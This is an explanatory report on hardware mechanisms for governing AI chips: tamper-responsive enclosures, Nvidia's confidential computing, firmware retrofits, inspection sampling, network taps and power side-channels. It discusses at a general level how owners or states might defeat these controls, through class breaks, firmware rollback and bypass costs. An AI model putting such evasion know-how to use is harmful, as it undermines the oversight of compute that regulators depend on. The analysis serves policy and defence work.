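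AI chips run at roughly one volt, so a chip that uses 1,200 watts needs more than 1,000 amps. Conductors carrying that much current need to be short and thick, so the circuits that lower the voltage sit right beside the chip. An enclosure around the chip would probably have to contain those circuits too, along with the heat they produce. Its voltage sensors would also have to distinguish an attack from the sudden changes in power use when a large job starts or stops.

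An H100's NVLink cables and connectors, which carry 900 gigabytes per second, have to pass through the enclosure without leaving a gap an attacker could use. The chip also has to encrypt the data before it leaves the enclosure. The 2024 report warns that these connections may be more extensive or delicate than those of a security module.

A sealed enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it, but AI chips fail fairly often, and repairing them means opening it. If 5% of chips failed each year, for example, an enclosure containing eight chips would have a 34% chance of at least one failure in its first year, and one containing 72 would have a 98% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, but at that rate about ten of the 72 would fail over three years, so the spares would add considerably to the cost. Spares also work better in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where central switches can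 route data around a failed chip, than in the grids Google uses for its own AI chips, where data passes through neighbouring chips and one failure disrupts the route.

A large enclosure is quicker to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack instead of fitting closely around one model of chip. But a single break-in gives the attacker every chip inside. The 2024 report found no major reason to expect a high manufacturing cost per enclosure, though there was no specific design to price. Discarded chips and lost working time could easily cost more than the enclosure.

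### FlexHEG's secure enclosure

FlexHEG's enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If sensors detected a break-in, the system would erase the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs attestations. In the 2024 version, it would also permanently disable the AI chip. The 2025 version makes this optional, because some agreements don't need it.

According to Petrie and Aarne, a tamper-evident enclosure and regular inspections are enough if governments only want to verify how chips have been used. If governments want to guarantee that chips will obey a rule even after an agreement collapses, the enclosure has to disable the chips before the owner can remove the guarantee processor.

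Each chip could regularly report that its enclosure was intact. Inspectors would investigate any chip that stopped reporting, which could reveal some attacks before the next inspection. Petrie and Aarne also suggest combining a small enclosure around the chip with a larger one around the board or server. The smaller one could go on early in the supply chain, and the larger one would make it harder to reach the chip with precise tools.

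Because the guarantee processor is a separate component, a smuggler could still divert AI chips from the factory before anyone installed it. Cryptographically pairing each AI chip with its guarantee processor, so that the chip won't run without it, would prevent this. Putting both on one piece of silicon would also work, but would make the guarantee processor harder for outsiders to inspect.

Prototypes have focused more on the processor than on the enclosure. In August 2024 the FlexHEG researchers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI chip. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The power-measuring prototype described earlier existed by April 2025, but Petrie and Aarne still listed a secure enclosure as future work, starting with the easier, tamper-evident kind. Their proposals for cooling and self-destruction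 are therefore much less certain to work than certified security modules, which customers can already buy.

### What Nvidia's confidential computing protects

AI chips already on sale have a more limited form of protection. Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied Nvidia's confidential computing on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). Nvidia assumes a fairly capable attacker, who may control the operating system and the software that divides the server among customers. The attacker may also install different firmware on the GPU, physically remove the GPU, or read and alter traffic between the GPU and the main processor.

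The main defences are signed firmware, encrypted traffic and a secret identity key that only one security processor on the GPU can use. On the server's main processor, Intel or AMD hardware isolates the customer's programs and encrypts their memory. The GPU depends on this isolation, so a flaw in the Intel or AMD hardware can also undermine the GPU's protection.

Data in memory inside the GPU's package is unencrypted while the chip works on it. Nvidia's threat model, its statement of which attacks the product should withstand, excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the package to probe the memory or internal connections. Gu and colleagues explain that modern packaging makes these attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This is reassuring for cloud customers, who need to worry only about the machine that holds their data, but less so when the attacker owns thousands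 of identical chips and can sacrifice some of them.

The threat model also excludes attacks on availability, because whoever controls a server can always turn it off. A customer whose job stops can move to another cloud company, but an owner who stops a chip from reporting to a regulator may be hiding a violation. The regulator therefore has to combine confidential computing with a rule about what happens when reports stop.

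Outsiders can't easily check how well the protection works, because Nvidia publishes only part of the design. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the rest from patents, talks and experiments, and these sources disagreed about which of two processors on the GPU performs attestation. Which one does so makes little difference to security, since Nvidia trusts both, but a government relying on the chip to verify a treaty would want to know.

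Newer products encrypt more of the connections between chips. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among a rack's 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. This leaves fewer unencrypted wires to tap, but it doesn't by itself protect unencrypted data inside a chip package that someone has opened.

### The overlap with protecting model weights

AI companies have their own reasons to want more secure hardware. A model's weights (its parameters) can be worth billions of dollars, and anyone who copies them has the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, describes how a company might protect its weights from the most capable states. It assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

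Much of the hardware they require would also serve governance:

| Feature | Use in protecting weights | Use in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and attestation | Send weights only to genuine chips running approved firmware | Check which chip is answering and what it runs |
| Encrypted links between chips | Stop a spy from copying weights off a cable | Limit which chips can work together |
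| Control over which code runs | Block programs that could leak weights | Block jobs that break a rule |
| Tamper protection around the processor and memory | Stop a thief from reading weights during computation | Stop the owner from reading keys or altering meters |

Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current products. Blackwell GPUs rely on the server's main processor to isolate GPU memory, but the researchers want the GPU to control this itself. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Their standard requires protection wherever sensitive data is unencrypted, not only around the root of trust. It lets each company choose its own tamper protection, which could include erasing secrets in response to tampering. Buyers would have to ask for these features before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory.

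This shared demand could make governance features much cheaper. If AI companies pay for tamper-responsive chips to keep out spies, regulators won't have to persuade chipmakers to develop them from scratch. The companies also have more ways to protect a chip than an inspector does. The draft standard calls for guarded buildings, interlocking doors and two authorised people present at all times, and a thief would have to get past these before reaching the hardware.

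A regulator can't rely on the building's security as the owner can, because the guards work for the owner. Chips that are secure enough for an AI company's own purposes may therefore not be secure enough to enforce rules on that company. A company protecting its weights would also control the keys that determine which programs its chips accept, so it could approve one that broke a government's rule. To prevent this, the chips would also have to require a signature from someone other than the owner.

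## How far can tamper resistance hold against a state?

Most experts who have studied the question think a determined state could probably defeat the protection on today's AI chips. They disagree more about how much this matters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by two MIRI researchers, assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars evading an agreement. It considers operating licences added to current chips by firmware update "very unlikely to be secure" against such a state. The researchers also doubt that existing chips have been tested rigorously enough to be trusted against a state.

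In a paper from an interdisciplinary workshop, O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says confidential computing offers some security, but that its designers did not build it to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about the whole approach. They judge from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but think that states can probably defeat them anyway. They find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost to break. Their optimism rests on a lower standard, under which a mechanism is secure enough if breaking it would cost most owners more than they would gain. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly acknowledges that firmware features won't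 be perfectly secure, but predicts that unauthorised use will become harder as better-protected chips make up more of the supply.

The MIRI researchers think verification and enforcement should go much further and make cheating several orders of magnitude more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take 100 times as long. They add that weaker measures could still be useful in combination.

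### Why experts doubt current chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case against relying on an AI chip's own security. It draws on 18 expert interviews and describes the unsolved problems as severe.

Some of these problems come from how chip companies work. Security can reduce a chip's performance or delay its release, and one interviewee said it was very difficult to convince companies to accept this. Others said that companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia said it had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders who report flaws. Companies with one rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, so a flaw that removed the licence requirement from all of them could be worth far more to their owner than the bounty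 for reporting it.

The interviewees also favoured giving security functions their own part of the chip, because a part that does nothing else is simpler to secure. Nvidia's GPUs instead use a processor that also handles other tasks.

Chipmakers could change these practices if customers or governments insisted, but other problems are harder to remove. The chip's designer, its factory or the building where it runs may belong to the party that the inspector distrusts. An update usually can't fix a flaw in the silicon or in the unchangeable start-up code, so replacing the chips may be the only complete remedy. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

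They conclude that, without a major effort, mechanisms inside AI chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair, though existing ones might be secure enough. They suggest also doing some of the checking in separate devices, such as network monitors and power sensors. Engineers could design these devices for security without slowing the AI chip, but would still have to protect them from tampering.

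### How long earlier products held

A class break uses a single flaw to defeat the protection on every unit of a product. With other breaks, the attacker has to repeat the work on each unit, so the difference matters a great deal when a rule covers thousands of chips.

Games consoles attract determined attackers, partly because some players want to run copied games. Sony's PlayStation 3 went about four years without a class break, until a mistake in how Sony signed software exposed a secret key. The Nintendo Switch, which uses an Nvidia processor, went about a year before researchers with physical access found one in its unchangeable start-up code. Nintendo could fix the code in new consoles but not in those it had already sold.

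Phones have become more secure. Baker and colleagues quote CNAS as saying that people commonly bypassed the iPhone's secure boot in the early to mid-2010s, but that by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update. Most of these bypasses were class breaks that Apple could close with new software. Updates would work less well for smuggled AI chips, because their owners would have strong reason to refuse them.

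Server processors have a worse record. Intel introduced SGX, an early form of confidential computing, in 2015, and by 2020 researchers had found many flaws in it, including class breaks that needed only software access. Baker and colleagues also report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

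SpaceX's Starlink satellite terminal lasted about two years before a researcher bypassed its secure boot by physically modifying the terminal. An attacker would have to modify each terminal separately, so this wasn't a class break. But the parts were cheap, so an attack that must be repeated on every device isn't necessarily expensive.

Nvidia has also tried to restrict what buyers do with its chips. To keep graphics cards available for gamers, it limited how fast some of them could mine cryptocurrency. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this as an example of a rule enforced by hardware. On the first card that had it, in 2021, the limit lasted about three weeks before Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it. This was a class break because any owner of the card could remove the limit by installing the driver.

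All these periods end with the first public break. A state could have found a flaw earlier and kept it secret, so the periods are upper limits on how long each product was secure. Few hobbyists can afford an H100, so the lack of a well-known break is weaker evidence of security for an AI chip than for a console.

A class break in firmware can also remain useful after the manufacturer has fixed it. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* points out that even a chip that blocks old firmware will accept any signed version newer than the minimum it has stored. An owner could therefore leave some chips without updates, wait for a flawed release, and run that release indefinitely.

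### What a bypass costs

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and its owner can bypass the restrictions for $1,000. The bypass adds about 3% to the cost of the chip, and a slightly smaller percentage to the cost of a whole cluster, which also needs buildings, power and networking. An increase that small would not deter anyone who badly wanted the computing power.

The cost rises quickly if the attack often destroys the chip, or if it takes expensive research to develop. A simple formula is

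cost per usable chip = (p + b) / s + F / N

where p is the price of a chip, b is the cost of attacking it, s is the share of attacked chips that still work afterwards, F is the one-off cost of developing the attack, and N is the number of usable chips the owner ends up with. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows the real costs.

| Attack | Cost per usable chip |
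|---|---|
| $1,000 per chip, always succeeds | $31,000 |
| $1,000 per chip, destroys half of them | $62,000 |
| $1,000 per chip, destroys nine in ten | $310,000 |
| Class break costing $100 million, used on 100,000 chips | $31,000 |
| Class break costing $100 million, used on 1,000 chips | $130,000 |

Class breaks, attacks that work on every chip of the same design once developed, favour large owners. A state with 100,000 chips can spend $100 million on research and still pay only 3% extra per chip. A defence that makes attackers destroy half their chips is therefore much more effective than one that costs them an extra $1,000 per chip. This is why Petrie gives priority to stopping attacks that are cheap to repeat on thousands of chips.

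On these figures, making each usable chip 100 times as expensive would raise its cost to $3 million. To reach that figure, a $1,000 attack would have to destroy about 99 of every 100 chips. Physical protection alone seems unlikely to achieve this, so a regime aiming for the MIRI researchers' standard would also need inspections and other measures.

An attack can also be too slow to be worthwhile. If it took a week per chip, 50 workstations would need 200 weeks, or nearly four years, to alter 10,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues assume that chips have a working life of three years, so the first chips would reach the end of theirs before the last were ready. With 500 workstations, the job would take only 20 weeks. A state might be able to set up that many unless the equipment or the people who can use it were scarce.

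Ansari thinks altering or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. This argument is convincing for attacks that need an ion beam and a skilled operator, but less so for cheap modifications like the one to the Starlink terminal. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious. They imagine a state assigning thousands of experts to the problem and setting up a systematic process for disabling the protection. Whether that would work depends on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and money each chip takes.

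How much this cost matters also depends on the owner's aim. An owner might need to alter thousands or millions of chips to avoid a licensing rule, but only one to steal a model's weights. Even $1 million per chip would be little to spend on stealing a model worth billions.

### What inspections add

Inspections add a second cost, the risk of being caught, which can deter an owner who could easily afford the attack itself. Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If they choose chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is approximately

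P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the share of chips that the owner has altered and n is the number the inspectors check. Suppose that a site has 10,000 chips and the owner has altered 1% of them, or 100 chips. If the inspectors check 300, the chance is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of altered chips, not on the size of the site. The same 300 checks would work almost as well at a site with 100,000 chips if the owner had altered 1,000 of them.

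This calculation assumes that the inspectors choose chips at random, that every altered chip shows a visible trace, and that the inspectors can reach all the chips at the site. If they recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 78%. If they recognised one in ten, it would fall to 26%. Good tamper evidence can therefore improve detection as much as a large increase in the number of inspections.

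Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing from nuclear monitoring, which combines tamper-evident seals with continuously recording cameras. Data centres usually have cameras already, though a regulator would need some assurance that the owner couldn't edit the recordings. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

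An owner might also keep altered chips away from inspectors by reporting them as lost or sending them for repair. If 5% of chips failed each year, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 500 real failures, and the owner could hide 100 altered chips among them. Inspectors could require the owner to keep failed chips for examination and explain any that were missing. They would also need a reliable list of the chips the owner should have, because a random sample from declared sites would not include chips in an undeclared building.

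Sampling works poorly when the owner has altered only a few chips. If ten of 10,000 chips are altered, inspectors who check 300 have about a 26% chance of finding at least one, and they would have to check about 2,600 to reach 95%. If tampering leaves permanent traces, four visits of 300 checks each would raise the chance to about 70%. Ten altered chips could be enough to steal a leading model, though they are too few to train one.

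Ansari proposes tamper evidence as the right standard against states, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state might succeed in attacking its own chips, but it would leave evidence that inspectors could find later. This approach works only if the state continues to admit inspectors and other governments have enough time to respond. If a forbidden training run takes three months and inspectors visit once a year, they may discover the run only after the model has been trained.

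### Can the buyer trust the hardware?

A state that buys foreign chips may fear that they contain hidden functions, as Chinese authorities have alleged of Nvidia's. Such a function could leak data or shut the chips down on a signal. Petrie and Aarne also mention functions that could slow a rival's AI development by introducing subtle errors, similar to the Stuxnet malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

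Ordinary testing can't rule out a hidden function that responds only to one secret 128-bit number, because testers might have to try as many as 2^128 numbers, or about 3.4 × 10^38, to trigger it.

The buyer could instead cut open some of the chips, photograph their circuits and compare them with the official design. But the chipmaker would have to reveal that design, one of its most valuable secrets, and the buyer would have to check 80 billion transistors on each H100. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design as an unsolved research problem. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing countermeasures, finds that none gives enough protection on its own, and recommends using several together.

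Strong tamper protection makes it harder for the buyer to check a chip for hidden functions. If an enclosure disables its chip whenever someone opens it, the buyer can't inspect the chip without losing it. The parties would have to inspect the components before sealing them, or agree to disable some finished units.

Random sampling helps here too, especially if the hidden function is in every unit, because the buyer then needs to find it only once. It works less well if someone has altered only a small number of units at the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest examining perhaps one finished device in every 1,000. This would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but less than a 10% chance if there were 100. They also suggest distributing devices to customers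 at random, so that whoever altered a batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

The inspecting side faces the same danger. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can add a back door that bypasses every other security mechanism. Among threats from states, Ansari considers this more serious than attacks on individual chips, because one change during design or manufacturing can affect a whole production run.

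A weakness could also be part of the official design. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think such a weakness would be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure, because engineers have fewer formal methods for proving that an enclosure is secure than for checking software or a chip's logic. As a remedy, they would prefer that rival states design the enclosure together and justify every choice to one another.

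If the states can't cooperate that closely, they could use the redundant guarantee processors described earlier. Each bloc would make its own, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then want its enclosures to be as strong as possible, because they would restrain its rival. This wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it could hide a way to restrict the other's chips. To prevent sabotage through the enclosure, their proposal would keep the self-destruct circuits completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

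These proposals make the added governance parts easier to trust, but not the AI chip beside them, whose design would stay secret. A guarantee processor that controls all data leaving the chip could make a hidden leak harder to exploit. It would offer less protection against a hidden function that corrupts the chip's calculations, although repeating a sample of them on other hardware might reveal the errors.

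### What protection suits which opponent?

A smuggler wants thousands of working chips at a reasonable price. Since inspectors can't follow the chips to their destination, the protection has to make each bypass expensive or likely to destroy the chip, and the firmware has to be free of class breaks. Ansari thinks well-resourced non-state groups could carry out some physical attacks with commercially available equipment, though not on an industrial scale. He also doubts that Petrie's off-switch circuits, at about 40,000 transistors each, leave enough room for the necessary defences. Firmware licences on existing chips could still stop smugglers who lack the expertise for physical attacks, until someone finds a class break and sells it to them.

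Less tamper resistance is needed against a company operating legally under a regulator than against a state. Ansari expects such a company to rely mainly on firmware changes and disguised workloads, which existing security features can address if the chipmaker implements them properly. The company also has to hide what it is doing from its own staff. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped the company cheat on pollution tests, as one of the larger known examples of this kind of deception. Anyone involved might report the company, so it would probably have to limit the scheme to a few trusted employees. Tamper-evident chips, random inspections and whistleblower protection are well suited to this kind of opponent.

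A state that wants to cheat secretly on an agreement it has signed could employ hundreds of specialists, and it may have helped to design the hardware. The parties would need to supervise production and inspect chips at random in the data centres. Baker and colleagues would add staff interviews and intelligence gathering, which provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chips.

Once a state has openly broken the agreement and expelled the inspectors, only an enclosure that disables the chips can still restrain it, and no AI chip on sale has one. An enclosure that held for only two years would still be useful, because two-thirds of a chip's three-year working life would be over by then. But the state could practise the attack on spare chips while it still appeared to comply, and have it ready on the day it withdrew.

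## What can be added to chips already installed?

The AI chips now in use shipped without a licence check, a guarantee processor or an enclosure that reacts to tampering. A retrofit adds a mechanism through either a firmware update or equipment fitted around the chips. An update is cheap and can go to thousands of chips at once, but it can only use the circuits already on the chip. External equipment doesn't depend on those circuits, but someone has to enter the data centre to install it.

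### What an update can change

Much of the firmware that controls an H100 comes packaged with the driver, the program through which a server's operating system controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues traced how it reaches the chip:

1. The driver unpacks the firmware and copies it into the server's ordinary memory.
2. The driver tells a security processor on the GPU where to find the first piece, and supplies its signature.
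3. The security processor copies that piece and checks Nvidia's signature before letting it run.
4. The first piece copies and checks the rest, then starts the GPU's main control program.

Nvidia can add a function to a chip it sold years ago by releasing a new driver. But the owner chooses which driver to install, and therefore which signed firmware the chip runs, unless the chip blocks older versions.

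An update can't change what the factory fixed, such as the H100's identity key and the first code it runs at start-up, or add hardware such as a voltage sensor, a shielding mesh or an encryption engine. A location check is well suited to an update because it needs little more than the key. A licence check also needs a counter that the owner can't reset, and an installed chip may have only a few spare bits of protected memory for one.

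Encrypting NVLink traffic between chips needed both new circuits and a software update. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says Blackwell's NVLink has circuits that encrypt data at close to full speed. These circuits did not work in eight-chip confidential systems at first, but the reply promised that a later release would enable them. A user then reported B200 systems running with full NVLink encryption under version 590 of the driver. Hopper apparently lacks these circuits, so no driver could give it the same feature at that speed.

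An update did give Hopper a weaker form of protection. According to Nvidia's announcement, servers with eight H100s or H200s gained a mode called Protected PCIe, which needs driver version 570 or later and firmware version 1.7.0 or later. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains that this mode puts all eight GPUs inside one customer's protected area. It encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the main processors but leaves NVLink unencrypted. That may be enough for a cloud customer worried about the provider's administrators. But it can't enforce a rule that limits which chips work together over NVLink by withholding encryption keys, because the chips don't need keys to communicate.

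An update might also add a meter of the chip's use. Nvidia's full confidential mode switches off the performance counters, but the white paper describes a developer mode that keeps the encryption on and leaves the counters readable. New firmware could perhaps read the counters and report only a total, though stopping the owner from resetting them may require hardware that these chips don't have.

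### Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell

The table compares the three Nvidia generations before Vera Rubin. Its first three rows describe security features, and the other four describe mechanisms that could use them.

| | Ampere (A100) | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | In the hardware, but offered only in a limited preview | Yes, in confidential mode | Yes, with or without confidential mode |
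| Memory inside the chip's package | Isolated, not encrypted | Isolated, not encrypted | Isolated; encryption unconfirmed |
| NVLink between chips | No encryption described | Not encrypted | Encrypted among up to eight chips |
| Signed location checks | Only if Nvidia makes attestation available | Worked in a demonstration on H100s | Possible |
| Operating licences in firmware | Unclear | Possible in principle | Possible in principle |
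| Certificates for a training run | Only with wider support for confidential mode | Worked on one H100 | Possible in principle on up to eight chips |
| NVLink limits enforced by encryption | No | No | Possible, if the owner doesn't control the keys |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) lists the A100, an Ampere chip, among those that don't support confidential computing. But Microsoft describes an A100 feature called Ampere Protected Memory, which includes a hardware root of trust, a unique identity for each chip and signed attestation reports. Microsoft offered it only in a private preview, on virtual machines with up to four A100s. At least some A100s therefore contain the key that a location check needs, but a regulator couldn't use it without Nvidia's help.

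The entry on Blackwell's memory is uncertain because the sources don't agree. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, a close relative of the B200, encrypts both NVLink and the memory in its package. Asad and Grunseid also describe data as encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured speed and did not audit the protection. In its white paper, Nvidia confirms the NVLink encryption but doesn't clearly claim that Blackwell encrypts the memory in its package. Memory encryption matters if an attacker might open the package to read a model's weights, but it makes no difference to a location check.

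The H100, a Hopper chip, can attest, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer attestation on Hopper. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a guide to installing the service's software, limits the service's attestation to Blackwell and newer chips, and to systems running outside confidential mode, which may explain the gap. A Hopper owner who wants attestation may therefore have to run the chip in confidential mode, while a Blackwell owner doesn't.

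Confidential mode reduces a chip's output for as long as it is in use. Chrapek and colleagues found a loss of 4–8% on an H100 running a small language model. The same loss across a cluster of 100,000 H100s would equal the output of 4,000 to 8,000 chips, worth $120 million to $240 million at $30,000 each. Newer chips still lose some output. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance on Blackwell, but its own measurements on a B300 server show losses of 1% to 7.5%.

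Other parts of the server can also prevent owners from using features their GPUs already have. Confidential mode works only with main processors that have Intel's or AMD's isolation features. Blackwell's faster way of encrypting traffic to those processors works only if they and any switch in between support it. An owner whose server lacks a suitable processor would have to replace the existing one, and possibly the board it sits on.

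Nvidia's location software followed the same order of generations. In December 2025, TRT World reported that it would probably arrive first on Blackwell, which has more extensive attestation features, and that Nvidia was looking at ways to support Hopper and Ampere. The released service partly supports Hopper, and Nvidia does not list Ampere as a supported generation. The H100 demonstration suggests that Hopper's hardware is not the main barrier to a signed location check.

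### Why an owner might not install the update

Most AI chips can't connect to the internet directly, so their owners have to install updates, whereas a phone maker can send an update straight to its customers' phones. Nvidia may not know who owns a chip, because chips often pass through a server maker and a reseller before reaching a data centre. Owners can also easily undo some kinds of retrofit. For example, the installation guide for Fleet Intelligence gives a single command that removes the software.

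Honest owners have reasons to cooperate, because they want bug fixes, new features and technical support, and most will want to buy more chips. Nvidia can make any of these depend on installing a governance feature, much as it now requires overseas neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. This works best on companies that are growing quickly and need Nvidia's next product.

None of this gives a smuggler enough reason to install a location or licence check. An owner who keeps old firmware misses later improvements, but a cluster that already runs its software well can do without them for years. Blocking old versions doesn't help either, because the block takes effect only once the owner installs the newer version. An update released now would therefore reach few of the chips already smuggled into China, which are the ones an export regulator most wants to restrict.

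A regulator can at least detect old firmware on chips that still attest. In the process that Gu and colleagues describe, a chip's report contains up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, which a verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia. The verifier also checks with Nvidia whether any of the certificates behind the report have been revoked. A regulator could use this process to reject versions with known flaws. But a chip that fails the comparison keeps computing, so failure matters little to an owner who doesn't have to pass an audit or reassure customers, as a cloud company might.

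Owners also dislike stopping servers that are earning money. If an H100 costs $30,000 and lasts three years, each hour uses up about

$30,000 / 26,280 = $1.14

of its value. Stopping 100,000 of them for an hour would therefore waste about $114,000, and stopping them for a day would waste $2.7 million. These are large sums, but the hour is only 0.004% of what the chips cost. The owner can also update servers in turn, or wait for a gap between training runs. A faulty update is a more serious risk, because it could leave thousands of chips unusable until someone fixes it. A careful operator would test new firmware on a few servers first, so even a willing owner may take weeks.

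The software is comparatively cheap and quick to produce. IAPS's location system is estimated to cost less than $1 million to develop, and Petrie's licence check to take about six months. Neither estimate includes the work of persuading owners to install the software.

### Seals, enclosures and cameras

Equipment outside the chip avoids many of these problems. It works with any generation of chip and doesn't depend on Nvidia's security design, which is why Baker and colleagues proposed doing some checks in separate devices. An inspector can also bring equipment that the chip's owner had no part in making.

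The simplest equipment is a numbered seal across the lid of a server, which shows an inspector whether anyone has opened the lid since the last visit. A full enclosure around the server or rack gives better evidence, because the owner can't reach the chips through a side panel or a cable opening. Enclosing a whole server leaves the existing cooling in place, which avoids much of the heat problem of a small enclosure around the chip. The owner still has to open the server when a chip fails, however.

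A retrofitted enclosure can't do everything a built-in one could. An installed H100 can't check whether it is inside an enclosure, and has no circuit that would disable it if someone broke in. The enclosure could contain a switch that cuts the server's power, but an owner who had opened it could connect another supply. New firmware could make the chip wait for a signed message from the enclosure before starting, though the protection would be only as strong as the firmware. Without such firmware, a retrofitted enclosure provides evidence of tampering and some delay, but the chip works normally once the owner has taken it out.

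Between inspections, cameras can show when someone opened a rack or carried a server away, which helps an inspector decide which seals to examine. They can't show what a chip is computing. Inspectors would probably want their own cameras, with recordings signed inside the camera so that nobody could replace them later. The owner may object to outsiders filming its equipment, and could reasonably ask that the cameras show only the rack doors.

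### Network taps and trusted network cards

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable to a monitoring device. On optical fibre, the tap can be a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light to a second receiver and can't send anything back into the network. This should reassure an owner worried that the inspector's equipment might interfere with the data centre.

The tap can't store all the traffic. A link running at 800 gigabits per second carries 100 gigabytes every second, or about 8.6 petabytes a day, and a large data centre has thousands of such links. A practical monitor would have to record only totals, timings and destinations, with perhaps a few short samples. If the owner encrypts the traffic, the monitor may be able to read only totals and timings.

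Even these would help check compliance with rules on large training runs. Heavy, regular traffic among hundreds of servers would contradict a claim that they were all running separate copies of a chatbot. Training methods designed to communicate rarely would be harder to identify, and the monitor would need access to every cable leaving the servers.

FlexHEG includes a variant that puts the guarantee processor in the network card instead of beside the AI chip. This variant best suits installed servers, because technicians can replace a network card without touching the GPUs. The card could restrict which servers work together and count the data they exchange.

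The card still can't control NVLink traffic inside a server, but for a rule about very large training runs, this is less of a weakness than it seems. Eight H100s, each performing at most about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, could do

8 × 2 × 10^15 × 9.46 × 10^7 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24

operations in three years of continuous work. That is about one-sixty-sixth of a limit of 10^26, so no single server could reach the limit in its working life. The owner would have to combine many servers, and the trusted cards could prevent or record that. The margin is smaller for newer racks that connect 72 chips directly. At the H100's speed, 72 chips would reach about a seventh of the limit in three years, and the chips in those racks are faster than H100s.

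The card also needs physical protection, because the owner could otherwise add an ordinary network card or put the original one back. The most plausible combination for existing servers is therefore a trusted card inside a tamper-evident enclosure with no other data connection.

None of the sources gives an installation time for this equipment, so this rough estimate assumes that a team needs one hour to fit a card and seal each server. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers, which means 50 teams would each have to work for 250 hours, or about six weeks of eight-hour days. The lost computing time would cost no more than in the earlier example of a one-hour update, because each server would stop for only an hour. Labour, new cards and enclosures would cost more, and the inspectors would need enough trained people to supervise 50 teams.

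### Telling training from inference by power use

Power measurement can reveal what a chip is doing even when there is no network traffic. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether an outsider could tell training from inference by measuring the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). This measurement is a side channel, meaning it captures a physical by-product of the computation instead of the data itself.

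They used a Rogowski probe, a flexible loop that closes around a cable and picks up the changing magnetic field of the current inside. It can be fitted without cutting the cable or installing software. The probe took about 10 million samples per second in five-second recordings.

The main dataset contains 930 recordings. Of these, 680 come from 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 cover 25 activities unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle.

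Training can be recognised from a chip's power use. In each training step, the chip runs the model on some data, works out how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters, which inference does not do. During the update, power use dips briefly and fluctuates in a distinctive way, probably because the speed of the chip's memory limits this phase more than the speed of its arithmetic does. A classifier first decided whether a recording of power use showed AI work, and then whether that work was training or inference.

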